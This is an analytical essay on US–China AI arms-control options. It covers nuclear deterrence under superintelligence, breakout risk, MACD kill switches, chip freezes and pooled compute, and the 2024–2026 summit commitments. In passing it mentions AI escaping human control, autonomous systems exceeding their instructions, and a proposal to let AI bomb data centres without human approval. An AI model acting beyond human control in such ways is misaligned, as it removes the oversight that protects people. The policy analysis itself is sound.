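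Secure deterrents also reduce the temptation to cheat by making it less valuable to win the race. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing control reaches 10%. If the rival's nuclear weapons cut the value of winning to a third, that threshold falls to about 3.6%.

However, if nuclear deterrents remain secure, the governments might feel less need for an agreement. Much of the pressure to sign one comes from each side's fear of the other, and secure deterrents would reduce that fear without making AI itself safer. A threat to destroy Beijing or Washington would do little to restrain an AI that had escaped human control.

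### If both expect deterrence to fail

If both governments are convinced that superintelligence will make the follower's nuclear weapons useless, the follower can build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or seek a treaty. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but he doubts that the leader would sign, because only the follower would gain.

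The leader would also have a reason to sign, because the follower's weapons still work today and a desperate government might use them. That reason would last only until the leader is safe from retaliation, so the follower would want an agreement quickly, while the leader would be tempted to prolong the talks.

The agreement would also need almost perfect inspection. One successful covert project would leave the victim unable to respond, much like the country facing 50 hidden warheads after giving up its own. Even perfect inspection wouldn't protect the follower from an open breakout, so the follower would probably demand that the leader give up much of its compute in advance.

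### If neither side is sure

At present, nobody knows whether superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence. This uncertainty may be more dangerous than knowing that it would.

The two governments could disagree about what an agreement is for if they judge the threat to deterrence differently. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 5% chance that superintelligence would let it disarm China, while China puts the chance at 50%. China would ask for strict limits and intrusive inspections, and the Americans would think it was exaggerating the danger to slow them down. If the United States refused, China might conclude that it was planning a breakout. If both governments expected deterrence to fail, they would at least be negotiating about the same danger.

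A nervous government would also start taking risks before its rival had built anything. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states less confident that they could retaliate are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems, for example by automating early warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. If early warning were automated, there might be no one to catch such an error. China might also fit warheads to its missiles in peacetime or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack.

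Such precautions could be especially harmful during a long pause in AI development. If they raised the chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance over 14 years would rise from 1.4% to 13%. These figures are invented, but they show how governments could prevent a dangerous AI race and still leave the world less safe.

It would also be hard for the United States to reassure China. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British planes collected radioactive particles from the air. A program that finds submarines in existing data would leave no such evidence. Inspectors could check that an AI company had obeyed the limits on training, but they wouldn't know what the US Navy had done with the company's models. To prove that it couldn't find Chinese submarines, the navy would have to reveal how well its sensors work, which would help China hide the submarines.

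China, however, has relied on uncertainty for decades. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear strategist, writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent depends on not letting a rival be confident of destroying every weapon. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and US attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, Press describes a similar view among optimists, who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

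This argument fits what we know about leaders. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would then risk American cities on it. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union even in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

Uncertainty may also make the follower less likely to attack. In Powell's model of preventive war, if war destroys a fifth of what the countries are competing for, a declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If China were certain that superintelligence would lower its chance of winning by 40 points, it would attack. If it put the probability of that drop at only 50%, the expected fall would be 20 points and it would wait. At 70%, the expected fall would be 28 points and it would still attack.

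So a deliberate attack seems most likely if the follower is certain that its deterrent will fail. Uncertainty is more dangerous mainly because it can lead to accidents and failed negotiations. The same odds can also restrain one government and frighten the other. If a first strike has a 55% chance of success, an American president has good reason not to order it, but China's leaders still face a 55% chance of losing their deterrent if he does. They would also have to worry that the next president might order it.

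Governments could reduce the uncertainty by making nuclear weapons easier to protect. China's build-up, which worries Washington, might help an AI agreement last. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead would have a 55% chance of destroying all of them if China had 600 separate warheads, but a 37% chance if it had 1,000. Lieber and Press warn that nuclear cuts may be dangerous while other ways of destroying the weapons keep improving, so demanding such cuts as part of an AI deal could be a mistake. Limits on Golden Dome would probably reassure China more, but the United States also wants missile defences against North Korea, which would not be part of the deal.

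## Physical ways to cancel the gain from breakout

Whether or not nuclear deterrence holds, a country has less reason to break out of an AI agreement if it would lose the chips it needs by doing so. The best-known way to do this is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), the part of Plan A that would let each party destroy the other's newer data centres if the agreement collapses. Other proposals are to close the chip factories, hand the chips to an international body or build limits into the chips.

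Any physical scheme has to stop an open breakout, which inspectors can't do. It has to work before the violator finishes and keep working when the violator tries to disable it. It also shouldn't give either country a new way to cripple the other in a surprise attack.

### Why a pause makes the next race faster

Suppose the United States and China stop AI research when superintelligence is one year away, but continue to build data centres. By the time the agreement collapses, they have ten times as much compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, they now work about 3.2 times as fast (√10) and finish the remaining year's work in less than four months.

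Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates from Plan A's figures that compute under the plan would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, compared with about three times under the square-root rule. The table shows how long one year's research would then take.

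| Growth in compute | If speed grows with the square root | If speed grows fivefold for every tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 100 times (2033) | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 4 days | 14 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe because, as a reader objected under the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post, an experiment that takes a week will still take a week on a bigger computer. If a tenth of the year's work consists of such waiting, the work takes at least five weeks, however many chips a country has. But five weeks would still leave the other country little time to find out what was happening and decide what to do.

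Unused algorithms would build up along with chips. The governments would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use, and a country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

### How MACD would work

MACD, which Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, covers only the data centres each country builds after the deal begins. According to Davidson, each country would also keep a reserve of stored chips, equal to its compute before the deal, which MACD would not threaten.

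With *kill switches*, the chips in new American data centres would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either country could shut down these chips in the other by withholding the messages, without entering a building or firing a missile.

How well the switch works depends on how long each message lasts. If it lasts a month, a country that breaks out just after receiving one can keep computing for a month, which by 2033 could be nearly all the time it needs. If it lasts an hour, the switch works quickly, but a cut cable or software fault could shut down much of a country's economy.

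*Third countries.* Governments may suspect that the other side has found a way around the codes, so Kokotajlo would add a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the data centres across its border. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the enemy could take them, leaving neither side with them. He thinks this is less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

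The two host countries are only examples, and they might refuse. TheZvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if Canada were chosen because the United States could easily attack the centres. TheZvi thinks good economic terms would solve this. Kokotajlo adds that a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, would gain influence over how AI develops. The host would have some of this influence because it could destroy the data centres too, so both rivals would have to trust it.

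Kokotajlo describes three situations that might lead a country to destroy its rival's data centres. The rival might go ahead with an intelligence explosion despite threats and pleas, it might stop letting others see into its data centres, or the two countries might come into conflict over something else, such as Taiwan. None of these would automatically lead to destruction. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would have to expect to lose its own, so Kokotajlo thinks it would do so only to prevent something worse, not over a tariff dispute.

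Destroying the new data centres would leave each country with roughly the compute it had when it signed the deal. In Davidson's account of Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the chips in storage and China has 8%. The destruction would therefore take the United States from less than twice China's compute to ten times as much.

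### What destruction would leave intact

Destroying the new chips would not fully restore the old position, because people would keep what they had learned. Suppose the countries were a year of racing away from superintelligence when the deal began, and legal research then continued at a twentieth of the racing pace for ten years. That research would complete half of the remaining work, so if the countries raced again with their old number of chips, they would be six months from superintelligence.

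A country planning a breakout could also copy its newest models and discoveries out of its data centres before the rival destroyed the centres. It could then load the copies onto its stored chips and start the next race with a lead. Network taps would make secret copying harder, but a country that was openly leaving the deal could disconnect them. Even after its data centres were destroyed, its engineers would know how to build and run large ones.

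Destroying new data centres would make hidden chips matter more. The covert project in the Plan A scenario starts with about 0.25% of the world's compute. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold while the project's stayed the same, its share would fall to about 0.0025%. Destroying the new data centres would bring it back to about 0.25%.

Phones and home computers are a much smaller worry. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Plan A team estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest training run on scattered machines so far was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips.

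Factories are harder to deal with. If they survived, they could soon replace the lost chips, and Plan A expects that by the 2030s there will be large numbers of robots that could build more factories. The plan would therefore keep factories and robots in special zones where the rival could destroy them too. Davidson points out that carrying out MACD would then mean destroying most of the physical economy.

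### Would anyone use it?

Davidson is most worried that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would decide not to. Under mutual assured destruction, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same reasoning, if the United States broke out of an AI agreement, China might leave the American data centres alone for fear of losing its own, and the threat of retaliation would then protect the country that broke the agreement.

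Suppose destruction would do China 30 units of harm, and a disaster caused by an American superintelligence would do it 100. China gains by carrying out its threat only if it sees more than a 30% chance of disaster. If its economy came to depend so heavily on AI that destruction would do 60 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed 60%. As this dependence grew over the course of the deal, the threat would become less believable, while growth in compute would make a breakout faster.

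China would have another reason to hesitate. It would go from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it just as the race resumed.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not go through with it. In his example, a new American president favours AI, and researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies announce they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't sure, but they think it will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He considers even this much better than the present situation, because people would have had several extra years to study the danger. He also expects that the other governments would destroy the data centres if they thought the United States was about to conquer them.

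Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat believable and save time, but nobody would be there to recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

### A missing procedure and a missing signal

The blogger 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the Plan A story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the AI is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

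1a3orn compares this with the World Trade Organization, which is supposed to settle disputes by rules rather than by which country is stronger. He thinks governments would want such rules in place before they gave a rival the power to cripple their economies. But any rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. With only two members there would be no majority, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

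Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He also argued that open research and MACD would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the plan would be worse than nothing, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. 1a3orn answered that the danger from AI seems vague and uncertain to a senior official, while the danger of letting a rival switch off the economy is concrete and immediate.

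He then raised two more objections. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a nuclear attack, and each side knows the other can, but an intelligence explosion would give no such signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and a rival could not be sure what would make them act.

Kokotajlo gives a partial answer in his interview. Under Plan A, data centres would publish records of their research as it happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot dangerous work almost immediately. But people reading the same records could still disagree about the danger, and Kokotajlo says his team's greatest concern is that regulators will approve something unsafe. These problems apply mostly to research that looks legal, because anyone could tell, without expert help, if a country expelled the inspectors and stopped publishing its records.

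1a3orn's other new objection is that a country might trigger MACD to get ahead. Suppose the American economy is worth 100 and loses 40% of its value without the new data centres, while China's is worth 80 and loses 20%. The United States would be left with 60 and China with 64, so China would be poorer than before but ahead of the United States.

A country that wants to dominate may accept a loss if its rival loses more, so Kokotajlo's view that destruction would cost too much to use lightly doesn't fully answer this concern. The United States might also use MACD, accepting the larger economic loss to regain its tenfold lead in compute. Each government could therefore have a reason to use MACD first, or fear that the other does.

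Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more favourable to MACD. In comments that TheZvi quotes, he prefers it to controls that let a few governments or companies cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. Under MACD, whoever acts would cause a "global compute winter" that also affects them.

That is true only if retaliation is certain. If China could switch off the American chips and protect its own, it would have a very good first-strike weapon. Engineers could reduce this danger by linking the two switches, so that if either country withheld its code, both countries' new chips would stop. But that wouldn't help the country whose economy depended more on AI.

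Davidson warns that the violator could also resist by secretly disabling the kill switches and landing troops to defend its data centres. He would ban each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. He also worries that a violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, so he would have AI systems everywhere refuse such requests.

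The arrangement gets harder to maintain with a third power. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country alone could stop a European breakout. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

### Making fewer chips

Governments could prevent a large stock of new chips from being built, so that they don't have to destroy it later. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger presents getting rid of compute as an alternative to both mass surveillance and letting anyone use AI to make biological weapons. The critic of Plan A who would destroy the chip factories and their machines would also break up the teams that run them, so that the teams' knowledge is lost.

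He argues that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. Checking that nobody is building a chip factory is much easier for a regulator than deciding whether a new training method is dangerous. The financial cost would be enormous, but he expects Plan A to frighten investors too. He guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market crash 30–50% as large as dismantling the whole industry would.

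Hidden chips would matter more if governments destroyed most of the legal stock. A secret stock of 100,000 chips is 0.05% of the 200 million in the 2029 example, but it would equal 10% of the legal stock if governments destroyed all but a million.

The hidden project would get ahead only because everyone else had stopped, not because it worked any faster. With a = 0.5, 100,000 chips would need about 32 years to do the work that 100 million could do in one. The danger would therefore be greatest if the ban lasted for decades and the cheater could replace chips as they wore out.

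Davidson prefers a milder version. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but keep the existing chips, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. A country that broke out would have no large reserve of new chips to switch to research. It could start building more, but that would take time, and its rival could see the construction.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative to his plan. The AI Futures Project also concedes in *Additional research for Plan A* that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. But nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new ones would leak to covert projects. Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to escape human control than larger versions of familiar ones.

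He would also like the extra compute for safety. Suppose researchers find a way to make AI trustworthy that needs ten times as much computation. If compute is growing quickly, they will have enough to use it after a year or two. If governments have frozen the supply, using the method could make progress ten times slower.

Davidson replies that a freeze leaves more options open. Governments that start with few chips can allow more later if they learn that this is safer. If they instead build huge numbers and then find that MACD doesn't work, they will have to persuade people to destroy chips that have become very valuable.

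### Pooling the chips or limiting what they can do

Governments could also put most advanced chips in a few secure sites run by an international body that would give companies and member states access to them. A country that left the arrangement would lose access immediately. The body could refuse to run a prohibited training job, so neither government would have to decide whether to wreck the other's economy.

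This works only if the departing country can't keep the machines. If half the shared chips were in Texas, the American government could seize them and continue on its own. The sites would have to be somewhere neither country could easily capture, which again raises the problem of finding hosts like Mongolia and Canada. Both governments would probably also want to keep separate chips for military work.

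Finke considers a joint AI project of this kind as a possible condition for relaxing an agreement. He warns that the project could require unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful compared with any of its members. Each member could guard against that by keeping its own means of shutting the project down, but it could then threaten to cut off the others.

A less centralised approach is to put the limits in the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists changes to chip designs among the ways to monitor and control how people develop and use AI. A chip could stop after a set number of operations unless its owner obtained a new licence. It could also limit how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. This would make it poor at training large models, which requires thousands of chips to work closely together, but still useful for answering customers'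 questions.

A permanent limit of this sort is already working when the breakout begins, so it doesn't depend on anyone's courage in a crisis. A rival also can't use it to switch off the economy. But it wouldn't stop a country from running the models it already had, including models that do AI research. The owner would also have the chips and could spend years looking for a way to remove the limit.

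Most existing chips would lack such limits, but this matters less if total compute is growing fast. Plan A projects that compute will grow about fivefold a year at first, so chips from before the deal would make up 20% of the total after one year and 4% after two. Under a freeze on new chips, the old ones would remain almost the entire stock, so a freeze doesn't combine well with these limits.

| Scheme | Would it stop an open breakout? | Would it act in time? | Could a violator tamper with it? | Could it serve as a first-strike weapon? |
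|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACD | Only if the rival is willing to use it | Codes could, but seizing sites might take days | The codes perhaps; foreign sites are harder to protect secretly | Yes |
| Dismantling chip production | It would delay one by years | Yes, since it is done in advance | By hiding chips, which then count for more | No |
| Pooled compute | Yes, unless a member seizes the sites | Yes, if the body controls access | By infiltrating the staff | Yes, if one member can cut off another |
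| Limits built into chips | It would slow training but not the use of existing models | Yes | Yes, because the owner has the chips | No, if nobody can change the limits remotely |

Dismantling chip production does best on these tests, mainly because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting to a breakout in time. It also requires governments to give up the most before anyone has broken a promise. A freeze on new chips would require them to give up less, but a country that broke out could still use all its existing chips. By the earlier estimate, the United States would then need about nine months for the last year's work. That is short, but much longer than the few weeks it might need after compute had grown a hundredfold.

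### How an agreement should end

In his work on leaving AI agreements, Finke also asks what should happen when one ends lawfully, which the hardware schemes mostly don't address. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful AI. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would need the member states' approval. If the states couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

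A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it also lets everyone know when the next race may start. Finke notes that developers who expect no renewal could use the remaining time to prepare. He assumes a cap on training, which doesn't necessarily limit the number of chips. If compute grew as it does in Plan A, it would increase more than a hundredfold in five years, and the race after the deadline could be over within weeks. The governments would have to deal with the extra chips before the agreement expired.

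Early withdrawal causes a similar problem. The Washington Naval Treaty bound its members for about 14 years and then required two years' notice. That gave other navies time to respond, because battleships take years to build. Finke's four months' notice would do little against a country that already had the chips and needed five weeks to break out.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could catch up. That may suit the United States and China, which are far ahead of everyone else. But he warns that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, particularly if nobody can stop its AI development. As an alternative, he mentions letting the members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, much as they would under MACD.

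Such keys could make a notice period more useful. An agreement could require a withdrawing country to let its newer chips shut down before its withdrawal took effect. If it kept them running, its rival would have a much clearer signal than a disputed judgement about research, and could withhold the codes. A country planning a sprint might give no notice, so the codes would have to expire within days throughout the agreement, and both economies would have to accept the risk of losing the use of those chips at short notice.

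## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that officials should keep discussing AI, and that each country should warn the other about serious AI incidents. In November 2026 they apparently also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, though the main evidence for this is what an American official said on television. They have not agreed to any limit on AI development or to any inspections.

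### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account of their meeting. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this statement as the forerunner of what Xi and President Trump have agreed since. The statement is part of a meeting summary, not a treaty, and it provides no way to check what either country does.

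The statement doesn't limit AI development. To violate it, a country would have to let AI decide when to launch, which might save a few minutes in a crisis but wouldn't destroy any of the rival's weapons. The violator would also risk starting a nuclear war through a software error. Both governments therefore have good reasons to comply even if they don't trust each other.

But an officer who makes the final decision might still rely on an AI system's false warning of an attack. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in February that both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Perry World House says governments find it fairly easy to reject letting an algorithm launch weapons by itself, but have not formally renounced it.

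Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published an account of what they had decided. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

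The dialogue's name is confusing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The talks therefore cover today's models too.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development. Two days before the summit, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

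A government could cheat by hiding an accident or by passing off a deliberate cyberattack as one. That might give it more time in a crisis, but the victim would still have its own evidence, and the cheater would be no closer to superintelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should be "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,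 2026), and neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

In the same interview, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different standards. His wording could also allow a general to approve an operation and leave every later decision to AI.

Cheating could be more useful here than with the nuclear statement. Drones that fire without waiting for permission might defeat drones that have to wait. That could decide a battle near Taiwan, but it wouldn't by itself stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

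| Measure | Where the commitment appears | Does it limit AI development? | What could a cheater gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | A written summary of the meeting | No | A slightly faster launch, with more risk of an accident |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Written accounts from both governments | No | Time to hide an accident or disguise an attack |
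| Humans in major military operations, November 2026 | Bessent's description of the talks | No | Faster weapons in a conventional battle |

### Why these measures were easier to agree

Lonergan calls the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, meaning non-binding steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to grow into a war. The United States and the Soviet Union used many such measures during the Cold War. She argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they come with no verification or enforcement.

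Governments can agree to these measures without much trust because they lose little if the other side cheats. Suppose an incident channel gives each country 2 units of benefit if both use it honestly, and each loses 0.1 units by running it. If the other side ignores it, a country loses only 0.1 units, so it should join if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its rival will be honest.

Now suppose a limit on AI development is also worth 2 if both countries keep it, but a country that complies loses 50 if its rival breaks out. To accept the limit, a country would need to be more than 96% sure that its rival will comply. These numbers are invented, and they leave out a country's own temptation to cheat, which would make the limit even harder to agree on.

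The smaller measures also avoid the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman described, because the two governments can answer a phone or exchange advice on testing without letting foreigners into their data centres. That makes the measures easy to accept, but the talks so far have given neither side any practice in verifying a limit.

### The expert dialogue's proposals

Some American and Chinese experts want the two governments to be much more specific. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations shortly before the September summit. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

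Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the attack.

Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise they could make the same promises but allow very different amounts of automation. The vague agreement Bessent described two months later has this weakness.

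These rules would make an accidental war less likely but would not protect either country's nuclear deterrent from a deliberate attack. A cyberattack that could cut every link between China's leaders and their missiles would be just as dangerous with an American president's order as without one. Sisson's rule would require a person to give that order but would not forbid the attack.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might treat the response as an attack. With a hotline, the first government could explain that it had not ordered the response and was still investigating.

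A hotline only works if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided what to say, which can take days. A hotline that slow would be of little use when automated cyberattacks are coming every second. It could be more useful in a dispute over an AI agreement, for instance if inspectors lost access to a data centre, because even a very fast breakout would probably take days or weeks.

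### China's reasons for and against a limit

Chinese officials have described dangers that a limit might reduce. In a 2021 position paper, they warned that military AI could lead governments to misjudge each other and upset the strategic balance. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, repeated the warning at a United Nations meeting in June 2026 and said weapons should remain under human control. Lonergan notes that Beijing also worries that AI could threaten Communist Party rule. A limit would also slow the United States, which China might otherwise be unable to catch.

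After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). This is the wording closest to the breakout problem, since a breakout would be an attempt to gain such an advantage. But Wang was explaining a general principle and did not specify what either country would have to stop doing.

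The two themes of China's summit statements, human control and preventing misuse, also concern how people use AI. A government could support both and still want the most capable models in the world. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

A limit agreed now might leave China in second place. Chinese officials argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and they have some reason to suspect that it will. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Beijing could see an American proposal to cap compute as the same policy with inspections added. In July, Chinese state media and commentators were already saying that Washington wanted AI talks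 because it feared China was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected further American controls, which they thought would make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons. In 2020 its chief arms-control official, Fu Cong, said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's size, which he knew they wouldn't do. The weaker country has reason to avoid such talks because it has fewer weapons to spare, and inspections might show its stronger rival where it is vulnerable.

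### America's reasons for and against a limit

Trump objects to slowing down mainly because he thinks it would help China catch up (SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026)). He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

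He has resisted even mild rules at home. In May 2026 he postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way". He signed a weaker version in June. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes this episode and quotes a White House document that calls "global AI dominance" the national strategy. That strategy is hard to reconcile with Wang's idea of fairness.

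Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown by the United States alone. A mutual limit would also bind China. But even if China never cheated, the United States could lose its lead, because China could keep working until it reached the permitted level. An American president might accept losing the lead to avoid a catastrophe, but not if he thinks the danger is small.

Bessent also says the United States should stay ahead because better American AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A limit would hold back defensive systems as well as offensive ones. He thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, waiting benefits the United States, so it has less reason to make concessions now.

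In a poll Ferguson cites, however, 76% of Americans said AI needs regulation, and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more regulation. But people who favour regulation don't necessarily favour a deal with China or a halt to development.

Some members of Congress go further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, and in November Casar called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026). The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

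An American ban would make it harder for a president to break out openly, since Congress would have to debate and repeal the law, and Beijing could watch it happen. The ban would not stop Chinese laboratories. If the United States passed it without waiting for an agreement, China would benefit from an American slowdown without limiting itself, and would have less reason to accept inspectors. Congress could avoid this by letting the ban take effect only once China had accepted a verified limit of its own.

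### Equal limits or equal cuts

Even if both governments wanted to limit chips, they would still have to agree on how many each could keep. In the earlier example, the United States has five-sixths of the world's 200 million chips and China has one-sixth. If each could keep 33 million, the United States would have to give up 80% of its chips and China none. If each gave up half, the United States would still have five times as many as China. After an open breakout, US research would run about 2.2 times as fast as China's, assuming speed grows with the square root of compute.

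China would probably call the equal cut unfair, and the United States would say the same about the equal limit. Equal numbers wouldn't make the agreement stable either, since in Gan's model evenly matched rivals find an agreement harder to keep. Nothing the two governments have published suggests that they have begun to discuss such a formula.

### Could small steps lead to a verified limit?

The Cold War is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Ferguson argues for a similar move towards détente through AI arms control, and thinks it would also reduce the pressure on American companies to compete so ruthlessly. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they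 need to.

The talks could also produce common testing methods and an incident channel, both of which a limit would need. If both countries tested models in the same way, they could more easily define a level that neither should exceed. Perry World House points out that many testing standards are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. A working incident channel would let a country accused of cheating explain itself before its rival restarted the race. That could keep a false alarm from ending an agreement, but a real cheater would also offer an innocent explanation, so inspectors would still have to check it.

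The 1972 US-Soviet missile limits depended on more than the hotline. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles, and both countries had satellites that could count the other's silos. Neither condition holds for AI, where China has far less compute than the US and no satellite can see what a chip is doing.

There may also be too little time for a channel to lead to limits. Nine years passed between the hotline and the missile limits, whereas the September pause proposal forecast fully automated AI research within one to two years. Trump and Xi took four months, from May to September, just to go from agreeing to talks to agreeing on a channel.

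Perry World House argues that people exaggerate this difficulty, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so an agreement made now would stay relevant. This is a good argument for rules about AI in nuclear command systems, but much less convincing for a limit on development, because a laboratory can automate its research without waiting for any army.

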